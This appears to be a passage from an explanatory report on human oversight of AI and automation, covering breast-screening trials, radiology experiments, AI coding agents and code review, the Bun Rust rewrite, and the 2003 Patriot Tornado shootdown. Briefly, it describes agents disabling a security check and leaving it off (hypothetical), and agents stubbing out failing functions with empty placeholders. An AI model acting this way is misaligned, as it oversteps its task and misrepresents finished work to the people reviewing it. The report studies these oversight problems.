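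Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, meaning those found at screening plus interval cancers, that were found at screening. With AI, this is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Most of the increase came from finding more cancers at screening. If the interval-cancer rate had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%.

The researchers assigned women to the two groups at random, so both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Yet doctors diagnosed about 8.0 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.8 in the other, including interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have appeared at a later screening, and earlier treatment may help those women. Others might never have caused harm, and diagnosing cancers of this kind is called overdiagnosis.

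*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that the additional cancers suggest a real benefit, since most were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, because some small invasive cancers grow slowly. The next screening round could be a better test, because fewer cancers should turn up in the group screened with AI if the AI mainly helped radiologists find the same cancers earlier.

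### Non-inferiority and the 12% figure

A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. In MASAI, AI-supported screening would count as non-inferior if the data ruled out an interval-cancer rate more than 20% higher than with double reading.

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below 1.20, so the trial met its target. It did not show that AI reduced interval cancers, because the confidence interval extends above 1. The table compares MASAI with two hypothetical results.

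| Ratio of interval-cancer rates (95% interval) | Non-inferior? | Shown to be lower? |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI: 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) | Yes | No |
| Hypothetical: 0.75 (0.60 to 0.94) | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothetical: 0.95 (0.70 to 1.29) | No | No |

Lund University announced "12 per cent fewer interval cancers", based on 82 cases with AI and 93 without. The count is correct, but if AI had no effect, chance would still produce a difference at least this large about 41% of the time. A 12% reduction is the best single estimate, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so they don't establish that AI reduces them.

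The announcement also lists 16% fewer invasive interval cancers, 19% fewer large ones and 27% fewer of the aggressive subtypes. Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons only as descriptions. The 27% reduction is the difference between 59 and 43 cases, and by a rough calculation, a difference at least that large would occur by chance more than one time in ten.

The non-inferiority result is still useful to a programme with too few radiologists, which needs to know whether it can drop most second readings without missing many more cancers. Given the trial's result, a large increase is unlikely, although the 20% margin would have allowed about 0.35 more interval cancers per 1,000 women.

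### Effects the trial cannot separate

In the AI group, one radiologist instead of two read most women's images, and the radiologists saw the AI's marks. The trial measured only the net result of these two differences, so the marks may have raised detection while the loss of the second reading lowered it. The marks may also have led some radiologists to rely too much on the AI, for example by looking less carefully at unmarked areas.

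A trial with four groups could separate these effects by testing double reading and score-based routing, each with and without marks.

Other studies give partial answers. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes AI-STREAM, a Korean study in which one radiologist read each examination. Cancer detection was 13.8% higher with AI support, so the AI's marks may help even when the number of radiologists stays the same. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, one radiologist plus AI was non-inferior to two radiologists for cancer detection, and so was AI alone. The review advises against combining these results with MASAI's because the three studies were designed to answer different questions.

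MASAI showed that the new arrangement found more cancers than double reading. It had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it does not show how much the remaining radiologists added to the AI. Showing complementarity would require both comparisons.

Routing by score also requires a given score to indicate the same cancer risk in every clinic. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography AI at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service. The live data differed enough from the earlier data that the researchers had to reset the AI's threshold. If a new scanner lowered the risk scores in a programme like MASAI, more women with cancer would have their mammograms read by only one radiologist. The programme's workload would also fall, so managers could mistake the fault for an improvement.

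### Normal labels and a safety net in Germany

The German study by Eisemann and colleagues, known as PRAIM, used AI without removing a reader. Two radiologists still read every examination, and the software could help either of them in two ways:

- It labelled an examination "normal" in the radiologist's worklist if the AI considered it very unlikely to show cancer.
- If the AI considered an examination highly suspicious, the software said nothing until the radiologist had read it. If she judged it unsuspicious, a "safety net" alert marked the suspicious area and asked her to reconsider.

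The normal label is advice that radiologists see before making their own judgment, while the safety net is AI review. A safety-net alert appeared in 2,233 of the 260,739 examinations in the AI group. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses.

Those 204 cases make up 12% of the cancers found in the AI group, but the other radiologist might have found some of them without the alert. The results cover detection and recalls but not interval cancers, so they don't show how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct.

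The normal labels were rarely wrong, as far as the radiologists could tell. Of 154,891 examinations with this label in the AI group, 20 led to a cancer diagnosis. If each of the two radiologists spent the average of 39 seconds on each examination, finding each of these cancers took about 170 hours of reading. The radiologists also recalled 1,885 women without cancer whose examinations had been labelled normal.

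Eisemann and colleagues simulated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations labelled normal. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the group without AI, and recalls 15.0% lower. They assumed that radiologists would read the remaining examinations as they did in the study. In practice, cancer would be more than twice as common among the images radiologists saw, which might change how readily they recall a woman.

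### What PRAIM's design allows

PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose whether to open each examination in the AI-supported viewer, and the researchers counted it in the AI group if at least one of its two radiologists had done so. The groups therefore differed from the start. The AI assessed both groups in the same way, and it labelled 59.4% of examinations normal in the AI group and 53.3% in the other.

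To allow for this, the researchers estimated how likely each examination was to end up in the AI group, given the AI's prediction and which radiologists read the examination. They then weighted each examination by its chance of ending up in the other group.

**Example: weighting 100 examinations**

Two radiologists read 100 examinations that the AI has labelled normal, using the AI viewer for 90 of them. Each of these 90 counts as 0.1 of an examination, and each of the other 10 as 0.9. Both sets then have a total weight of 9, so the comparison is balanced.

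The adjustment made a large difference:

| Result per 1,000 women | AI group | Group without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%) |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% (95% interval −6.5% to 1.7%) |

Without the adjustment, AI would appear to cause many more recalls. The adjusted figures may still be right, but readers have to trust that the researchers allowed for every important difference. For example, a radiologist might use the AI viewer more often when she is alert, which no record would show.

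The researchers checked for such hidden differences with a placebo analysis, which should show no effect if the method is sound. The estimated difference was 0.8%, with an interval from −9.9% to 11.6%. This is reassuring, but a moderate bias could remain. Adjusting for age, breast density and previous screening did not change the main result.

PRAIM's design has the advantage of showing AI in ordinary use, with 119 radiologists at 12 sites and equipment from five manufacturers. Together, PRAIM and MASAI make it more plausible that AI support increases cancer detection in routine screening. However, the additional cancers may differ in kind from those found without AI. PRAIM found one additional cancer per 1,000 women with AI support, and about 60% of these additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that raises more concern about overdiagnosis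 than invasive cancer does.

PRAIM provides little evidence about time saved. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations labelled normal and 67 seconds on the others, but easy images would take less time even without a label. The researchers could not measure reading times in the group without AI.

### Why advice added little for chest X-rays

Radiologists in both screening studies could see the AI's output and made the final decision. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether it would be better to give each case to either a radiologist or an AI.

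In one experiment, 227 radiologists examined chest X-rays of past patients. For each possible finding, such as a cloudy area in the lung that may indicate pneumonia, they estimated the probability that it was present and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. They saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI used only the X-ray.

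The researchers ran three versions:

- 159 radiologists each judged 60 patients, 15 under each condition, and never saw the same patient twice.
- 33 radiologists judged 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient.
- 35 radiologists judged 50 patients without AI and then judged them again with it.

The first version avoids any effect of memory. The other two show how the same radiologist changes her estimate for the same patient when she sees the AI's. In all three, the correct answer was the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, so "accuracy" means agreement with specialists, not with a confirmed diagnosis.

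The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its probabilities, their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's, but their average error did not fall significantly and they took about 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, which suggests that radiologists can add information the AI lacks.

The average combines two opposite effects. The AI's prediction made radiologists more accurate when it gave a finding a very low probability, but less accurate when it gave a probability in the middle of the range.

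*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed the same experiment using 15 findings. Average accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. Radiologists gained more from AI if they were less accurate on their own, or if their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. Training radiologists to judge their own accuracy might make AI advice more useful, but these two patterns are correlations and the experiment did not test such training.

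### Two mistakes in using a prediction

Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model to the radiologists' estimates, expressed as the odds that a finding is present:

log(final odds) = 0.88 × log(own odds) + 0.26 × log(AI evidence).

The AI evidence is how many times more likely the AI is to give this prediction when the finding is present than when it is absent. An ideal reader would give both terms a weight of 1. Radiologists gave the AI evidence a weight of only 0.26, which means they under-relied on the AI's predictions.

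The radiologists' second mistake was ignoring the overlap between the AI's prediction and their own reading. Both are based on the same X-ray, so the prediction partly repeats information the radiologist has already taken into account. An ideal reader would count only what the prediction adds to her own reading. The best-fitting version of the model was one in which radiologists treated the prediction and their own reading as independent.

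**Example: a faint shadow**

Suppose a finding is present in 10% of patients. A radiologist sees a faint shadow on an X-ray and estimates a probability of 20%. The AI gives 30%. The odds at 30% are about 3.9 times the odds at 10%, so the AI's estimate looks like evidence that the finding is present. If the AI's evidence were independent of hers, her estimate should rise to 49%. With the weights in the model, it rises only to about 30%.

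But suppose the AI usually gives 50% for X-rays with a shadow like this one. Its 30% is then mildly reassuring, and the radiologist should have lowered her estimate below 20% instead of raising it.

A radiologist who only underweighted the prediction would still move towards the right answer, so she would benefit, but less. Ignoring the overlap can leave her worse off than if she had never seen the prediction, which explains why uncertain predictions reduced accuracy.

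The psychological explanation is less certain than the experimental result. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked people to judge from photographs whether someone was over 21, and found that two other models fitted the results better than one of this type. The participants saw a verbal recommendation rather than a probability, so the finding may not apply to radiologists.

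### Assigning each case to a person or an AI

Agarwal and colleagues used the experimental results, without relying on that model, to work out who should decide each case. For each level of the AI's prediction, their rule compares the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist with AI advice. It chooses the option with the lowest total cost:

m × L + C.

L is the expected harm from wrong decisions, measured in missed findings, and m is the dollar cost of one missed finding. C is the cost of the reading, which the researchers set at $10 for a radiologist and $0 for the AI. They estimated from the radiologists' choices that a false alarm does about half as much harm as a missed finding.

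**Example: two X-rays**

Suppose a missed finding costs $1,000 and a false alarm costs $500. If the AI gives a 2% probability of a finding, it recommends no follow-up, and the expected harm is 2% of $1,000, or $20. If it gives 40%, it recommends follow-up, which has a 60% chance of being a false alarm, so the expected harm is 60% of $500, or $300. The radiologist's figures below are invented and include the $10 fee.

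| AI's probability | AI alone | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with AI | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $20 | $40 | $35 | AI alone |
| 40% | $300 | $210 | $230 | Radiologist alone |

At 2%, advice makes the radiologist more accurate, but the AI alone still does better and costs less. At 40%, the radiologist does best without advice. Giving everyone advice would be second best in both cases.

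The results for cloudy areas in the lung followed this pattern. The rule gave almost every case to the AI when a missed finding cost less than $100, but when the cost was high enough, radiologists took part in 51% of cases, usually without seeing the AI's prediction. If the radiologists were ideal readers, the rule would give them the AI's advice much more often, so better training could change the best division of cases.

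Unlike the confirmation tree, this rule never involves a second person. That saves time, but no one can catch the mistakes the AI makes in cases it decides alone.

The rule handles only one finding at a time. An X-ray clearly free of pneumonia could still show a broken rib, so a hospital could not use the rule to leave the whole image to the AI. The researchers also did not try the rule on new cases. Radiologists who knew they were receiving only the uncertain X-rays might read them differently.

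### A test of the rule in fact-checking

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) developed a simpler way to find such a rule and tested the result in a second experiment. Online participants judged whether statements were true or false, and GPT-4o supplied the AI's probabilities.

The method requires measuring one quantity, V(x), which is how often people are right after seeing the AI's probability x that a statement is true. If the AI's probabilities are well calibrated, the AI alone is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The AI should decide whenever this probability is higher than V(x).

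For example, a calibrated AI is right on 95% of the images for which it reports 95% confidence. If radiologists who see that figure are right on only 88% of those images, the AI should decide. If the AI reports 60% confidence and radiologists who see this are right 72% of the time, the radiologists should decide.

V(x) already includes the effects of distrust, overconfidence and reduced effort, so the researchers don't have to model them separately. But they have to assume that V(x) doesn't depend on which other cases the AI decides.

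The second experiment supported this assumption. The researchers tested five arrangements, and accuracy in each was within 1.6 percentage points of their prediction. Two results matter most for dividing work:

- When the AI decided the cases it was confident about, people did about equally well on the others with or without seeing its prediction.
- When people had to decide every case, they did significantly better with the AI's prediction than without it.

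Advice is therefore useful where law or policy requires a person to decide every case, but in this task it added almost nothing once the AI handled the clear cases. Uncertain predictions were less harmful here than in the X-ray experiment. Under-reliance also had a different cause. The fact-checkers gave the AI's predictions appropriate weight but were too confident in their own judgment.

The researchers also estimated the results with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model. People would still receive some cases, but far fewer, and people and the AI together would be negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. The researchers ran no new experiment, so the estimate assumes that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's.

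### Five years of scans for blood clots

Neither experiment shows how radiologists respond to an AI they use for years. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists at a large US health system who read 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The health system introduced an AI at eight sites between 2019 and 2022.

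When the AI detects a clot, it moves the scan to the front of the queue and shows an orange alert with the suspicious area highlighted. Other scans keep their place and get a grey symbol. This delegates the order of work to the AI, but a radiologist still reads every scan.

Radiologists agreed with the AI on 84% of the scans it flagged and 97% of those it didn't. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative results more readily than positive ones. But a difference like this can arise even if radiologists don't distrust the AI, because most patients have no clot.

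**Example: a radiologist who is always right**

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a clot. The AI has a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 86%, averages from earlier research on such systems. It flags 88 patients with a clot and 126 without one, and misses 12 clots among the other 786 patients. A radiologist who made no mistakes would agree with only 41% of the flags but 98% of the negative results.

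Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive results in the first year but only 12% by the second, after which the rate stabilised. The high initial rate is consistent with the X-ray experiment, in which radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. The later fall suggests that a rule based on how radiologists use a new AI may be out of date a year later.

The fall could mean that radiologists learned when the AI was right or that they stopped checking it carefully, and agreement rates don't show which. Some radiologists still rejected half of the AI's positive results while others accepted nearly all of them, so a single assignment rule might not suit everyone.

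Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also report that the monthly number of these scans per radiologist nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4, while the time from order to diagnosis stayed at 3.6 hours. That time includes waiting, so it doesn't measure how long a reading takes. Total scans rose by only 16%. If both figures cover the same period, about 40% fewer radiologists were reading these scans each month, and the rise per person may reflect a change in who did the work. Those who remained would also have gained more practice, which could help explain the fall in rejections.

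The share of patients who died was roughly the same before and after the hospitals introduced the AI. This makes it less likely that the AI caused great harm, but it can't show whether diagnoses became more accurate.

Given the 97% agreement, a hospital might consider not having radiologists read the scans that the AI marks negative. Whether this would be safe depends on the few scans where a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the AI had not detected, since more than 30% of patients with untreated pulmonary embolism die. When these patients had follow-up scans within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI agreed in 54% of the scans that there was no clot. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot. Only a small share of all patients had a second scan, and doctors did not choose them at random.

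The researchers plan to estimate the AI's effect on accuracy and patients' health by using its gradual introduction and the nearly random matching of patients to radiologists. To test the assignment rule itself, they would also need a reliable diagnosis for each patient and a comparison with radiologists who did not see the AI's result.

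## AI agents write software and people review it

An AI agent that writes software may open dozens of files, run commands and make many small decisions before it hands anything over. Someone who delegates a task to the agent has to check the result, the actions it took and the choices it made along the way, whereas a radiologist who checks an AI's reading compares one image with one answer.

**Example: a slow checkout page**

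A developer asks an agent to speed up the checkout page of an online shop. The agent reports that the page now loads in half the time.

- The result is the faster page. The developer can measure its speed and place a test order.
- The actions are the steps the agent took. It may have switched off a security check to get a test running and left it off.
- The choices are the options it picked over others. It may have stored prices for an hour instead of looking them up each time, so some customers will see an outdated price.

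The test order would probably reveal neither problem. The chance of an error also grows as a task gets longer. If an agent makes 20 decisions and each has an independent 98% chance of being right, all 20 will be right in only 67% of tasks.

### A company that doubled its output

Developers usually submit their work as a pull request, a set of edits that a colleague reads before the team merges it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests and 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools and put no limit on their use.

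By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. About 90% of pull requests were labeled AI-authored. AI may not have caused the whole increase, because developers chose when to start using it and the company was changing in other ways. After comparing developers with coworkers in the same months, He and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied output by about 1.46. Two stricter methods gave smaller average effects that were not statistically significant at the 5% level.

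The company's total number of pull requests grew even more, to 3.1 times the earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times the earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |
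| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Like an unedited medical note, an approval without comment doesn't show how carefully anyone checked.

The number of pull requests without human review grew more than their share did, because the total also grew. If the 89% applies to early 2025, 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human review then. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, and about 99 of those 310 had no human review, nine times as many as before.

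Pull requests with the AI label took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review than the same author's other pull requests of similar size from the same month. They also drew about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision. The 20% is elapsed time, including waiting, so it doesn't measure how long anyone spent reading.

Pull requests that received written comments also moved more slowly than before. Before output rose, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first edit to merging, compared with 114 hours at the peak and about 73 hours in 2026. Delays across all pull requests shrank in 2026 mainly because more pull requests received no written comments.

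### What a flat revert rate can hide

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell by six percentage points. The merge rate is weak evidence of quality, because a team that reviews less strictly can merge worse code at the same rate.

The share of reverts, which undo merged changes, fell slightly. This is better evidence, since a harmful change should eventually cause trouble. But a revert happens only if someone notices the defect, traces it to the right change and undoes that change instead of writing a fix.

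**Example: twice the defects, the same revert rate**

Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 merged changes contain a defect and engineers revert a quarter of these, or 5. Review then weakens, and 40 defective changes get through. If engineers now revert only an eighth of them because AI has made fixes so quick to write, they still revert 5. The revert rate stays the same even though twice as many defects have reached users.

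The researchers estimate that bug-fix pull requests per developer at the company grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, the developer responsible for it was busier than usual, but bug fixes increased no more than new features, which is more reassuring. This check is coarse because the data don't show whether a fix touched the same files as the earlier change.

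He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly. They can't rule out slower costs, such as code that becomes harder to maintain.

### How to spend limited review time

If output doubles and total review time stays the same, reviewers have half as much time for each change. At this company the changes also got longer, with the median rising from 35 lines to 61. Reviewers would then have half the time to read 1.7 times as many lines, or about 29% of the original time per line.

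A team can avoid this by adding reviewers, having an AI review some changes, checking a random sample, or giving people the riskiest changes to review.

**Example: 40 hours of review a week**

A team has 40 hours a week for review and receives 160 changes, so each gets 15 minutes. Twenty of the changes contain a serious defect, and a 15-minute review finds 60% of them. Output then doubles to 320 changes, 40 of which contain a serious defect. If the team still reviews every change, each gets 7.5 minutes, and a review that short finds only 40% of the defects. The riskiest half of the changes contains 30 of the 40 defects. An AI reviewer finds half of the defects in the changes it reads.

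| How the team uses its 40 hours | Defects found | Defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Before: all 160 changes, 15 minutes each | 12 | 8 |
| All 320 changes, 7.5 minutes each | 16 | 24 |
| A random half, 15 minutes each | 12 | 28 |
| The riskiest half, 15 minutes each | 18 | 22 |
| The riskiest half, with AI review of the rest | 23 | 17 |

With these hypothetical numbers, the best option still misses about twice as many defects as the team did before. This estimate also assumes that responding to the AI's comments takes none of the 40 hours.

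Reviewing the random half turns up the fewest defects, but it lets the team estimate how many are in the changes nobody read. A team that ranks changes by risk could spend an hour or two reviewing a random sample of the low-risk ones to check whether the ranking works.

The company in the study relied mostly on AI review and later began approving some changes automatically. He and colleagues recommend that organisations decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and track the code that people no longer read.

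### Tests instead of line-by-line review

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a project in which people could hardly have read every line of code. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs, and used AI agents to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory mistakes that had caused crashes in Bun.

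The original had 535,496 lines, and the translation added about a million. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work, to read the added lines. Sumner reports that the agents finished in 11 days under his supervision and that the work cost about $165,000 at standard prices. He estimates that three engineers would have needed a year.

Sumner is reporting on his own work and has an interest in the result, since Anthropic employs him, owns Bun and makes Claude, the AI model he used. Willison (2026) provides outside support for the claim that the translation is in wide use. He inspected his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and found the names of 563 Rust files and an unreleased Bun version number. These findings don't address the claims about how much work the translation took or how well it runs.

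The work went roughly as follows:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig code in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide.
2. He tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448.
3. One copy of Claude translated each file. Two others, which did not see the first one's reasoning, looked for errors, and a fourth made the corrections.
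4. The agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and then worked through the failing tests until every test passed on six platforms.

A test runs the program on a chosen input and checks the output. Bun already had about 60,000 tests containing more than a million checks. The tests are written in TypeScript, which neither version of Bun is built in, so the team could run the same tests on both. The old program's output also served as the correct answer, because the new program was supposed to behave the same way. Few software projects start with such a complete definition of success.

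Sumner read many of the files side by side with the originals, but he spent most of his time watching the process. When some functions would not compile and the agents began replacing them with empty placeholders, he changed the agents' instructions instead of repairing the code himself. Before merging, he confirmed that the tests were running and that the agents had not skipped any.

### Errors that passed the tests

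By July 2026, about eight weeks after the merge, the team had found and fixed 19 regressions, things that had worked in the old version and broke in the new one. Several show how a fault can get past a large set of tests:

- One line of code ran in the version developers use for debugging, but Rust left it out of the version that users receive. This sometimes broke the feature that updates a web page while a developer edits it.
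- An agent had left a temporary number in place, which cut the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded the lower limit and crashed.
- One command printed a stray letter after package names, so "oxfmt" appeared as "oxfmtr".

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, objects in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) that the same tests had already missed many bugs in the old version. He therefore doubts that passing them shows that a million lines of what he calls unreviewed code are reliable. He has an interest too, since Bun was one of the best-known programs written in Zig. "Unreviewed" is too strong, because AI reviewers checked every line and Sumner read part of the code.

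But his main point is sound, and Sumner's own figures support it. The new version fixes 128 bugs that users can reproduce in the last Zig version, and the tests had kept none of them from reaching users. Passing the tests is good evidence that the translation matches the original in the behavior the tests cover, but it doesn't show that the original was right, or that the program is secure and easy to maintain.

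The AI reviewers caught some faults that tests might have missed. In one case, the code compiled and looked plausible but would have freed the same piece of memory twice. Sumner doesn't report how many errors the reviewers missed or how often they raised false alarms, so it's unclear from his account how much they contributed beyond the tests.

### A workflow instead of a chat record

Most delegated tasks have no large set of tests, so people have to judge the work from what the agent shows them. This is usually either a short progress list and a final answer, or a long log. People check less when checking is slow, as they do with AI-drafted medical notes.

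Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, tested a different display. Their software, Trace2Flow, turns a finished task into a diagram with a box for each step and lines showing how information passed between steps. Users can open a box to see that step's input and output.

Twenty people who used AI agents at least weekly reviewed recorded tasks, such as screening CVs or sorting news articles. Each participant reviewed some tasks with a chat record alone and others with the diagram as well, in 46 sessions overall. Participants said whether the agent had completed each task correctly, then answered questions about how it had worked.

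Participants recalled 94% of the agent's main steps with the diagram and 78% without it. They also answered more of the questions about the process correctly (82% compared with 57%). Their judgments of the agent's work improved too:

| Error in the task | Correct judgments with chat only | Correct judgments with the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| The agent accepted a fictional place in a CV as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
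| The user's instructions sent two groups of articles to the wrong places | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The user's instructions left out a separate list of non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent saved old customer reviews along with the new ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| All sessions | 7 of 23 (30%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |

The overall difference was statistically significant. The diagram seems to have helped most when the error changed the shape of the process, such as by leaving out a branch for the third list. It helped little with the CV, because the step looked normal and only the place name was wrong.

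Accuracy also varied with how people used the diagram. Those who compared sources, such as the instructions and the output, were right in 17 of 23 sessions, compared with 1 of 10 for those who looked only at the agent's final output. Wu and colleagues did not assign these habits at random, so some of the gap may be because more careful participants were more likely to compare sources.

The results for individual tasks come from five or six sessions each, so they could easily change in a larger study. The researchers also refined Trace2Flow on the same tasks they used in the experiment, so its diagrams may be less accurate on other tasks.

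A more basic limitation is that every recorded task contained an error. A participant who distrusted everything would have scored 100%, so the experiment measures something like sensitivity but not specificity. If the diagram only made people more suspicious, they would also reject more good work. The paper also doesn't report how long the reviews took, so the diagram's effect on review time is unknown.

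### Good engineering and poor choices

A diagram can show that an agent tried one method and dropped another, but a reviewer needs expertise to see that this was a mistake. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied a task that depends heavily on such choices. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of AI use and additional computing power to produce a paper.

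The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every result. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

Researchers who had worked on the original papers then graded the agents' papers on the conference's scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). They gave one a 2 and the other a 1. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the researchers' own, but rejected them after small, weak tests. One planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

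Checking only the code would have missed these problems. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented their results. The experiments ran as described, but they were the wrong ones to support the conclusions.

AI review didn't solve the problem either. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But it listed them among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Both papers were poor, so the study can't show whether this reviewer would have recognised a good one.

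Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and may have favoured the approach they had taken themselves. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, produced similar results. Newer models may do better, and the researchers plan to test some of them.

Grading of this kind also takes days of work by people who already know the question well. An earlier check might take less time. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours, so an expert who read their plans then could have objected before the agents spent several more days on weaker goals. The study didn't test whether the agents would have used the advice well.

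## Air-defence crews supervise automated engagement

An air-defence crew may have only a minute to decide whether to fire at an approaching object, and the object may hit its target if the crew waits too long. This makes delay riskier than it is for a software team, which can leave a risky change unmerged until someone has time to read it.

The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them by computer and fires missiles to intercept them. In 2003 the computer followed criteria that engineers had written, so this is automation, not modern AI. It is still a form of delegation, because the computer classifies each object and the crew can overrule it.

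In March 2003, at the start of the Iraq war, a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado for an enemy missile and shot it down over Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator.

### The minute before the launch

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry, which reconstructed these events:

1. The Tornado was returning from a mission over Iraq at night and began to descend towards its base, following the published speed and height procedures.
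2. The descent met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. A symbol on the crew's display showed such a missile coming straight towards them.
3. Patriot sent the object an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, to which friendly aircraft reply automatically. No reply came.
4. The crew had about one minute to decide. Their rules allowed them to fire at an anti-radiation missile in self-defence.
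5. The crew launched a missile, which destroyed the Tornado.

The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The summary doesn't state whether Patriot needed an order to fire or would have fired unless someone stopped it. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, implies in *Patriot Wars* that the system was in its automatic mode, in which it fires by default. In either case, nobody rejected the computer's classification in time.

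### Faults before and during the crew's review

The crew's decision was the last of several failures:

| Type of fault | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Classification | The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, so they were broad enough to fit a descending aircraft. |
| Identification | The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit didn't display. The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. |
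| Communications | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery, and couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace. |
| Training | Crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. They practised on generic threats, not on Iraqi ones or false alarms. |
| Human review | The crew accepted the classification without independent evidence that it was right. |

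The inquiry found that the crew had followed the rules for self-defence, but it criticised those rules. It also noted that planners could have considered the positions of Patriot batteries when they set the Tornado's route home.

The missile symbol and the missing IFF reply were not independent evidence, because the computer had already used the missing reply to classify the object as a missile. Radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment made a similar mistake when they treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading. A view of the wider airspace would have been a better check, and the inquiry thought it would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

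### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance throughout the war. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none of them caused damage or deaths. But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same 30 days, or more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

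**Example: one mistake in 10,000 flights**

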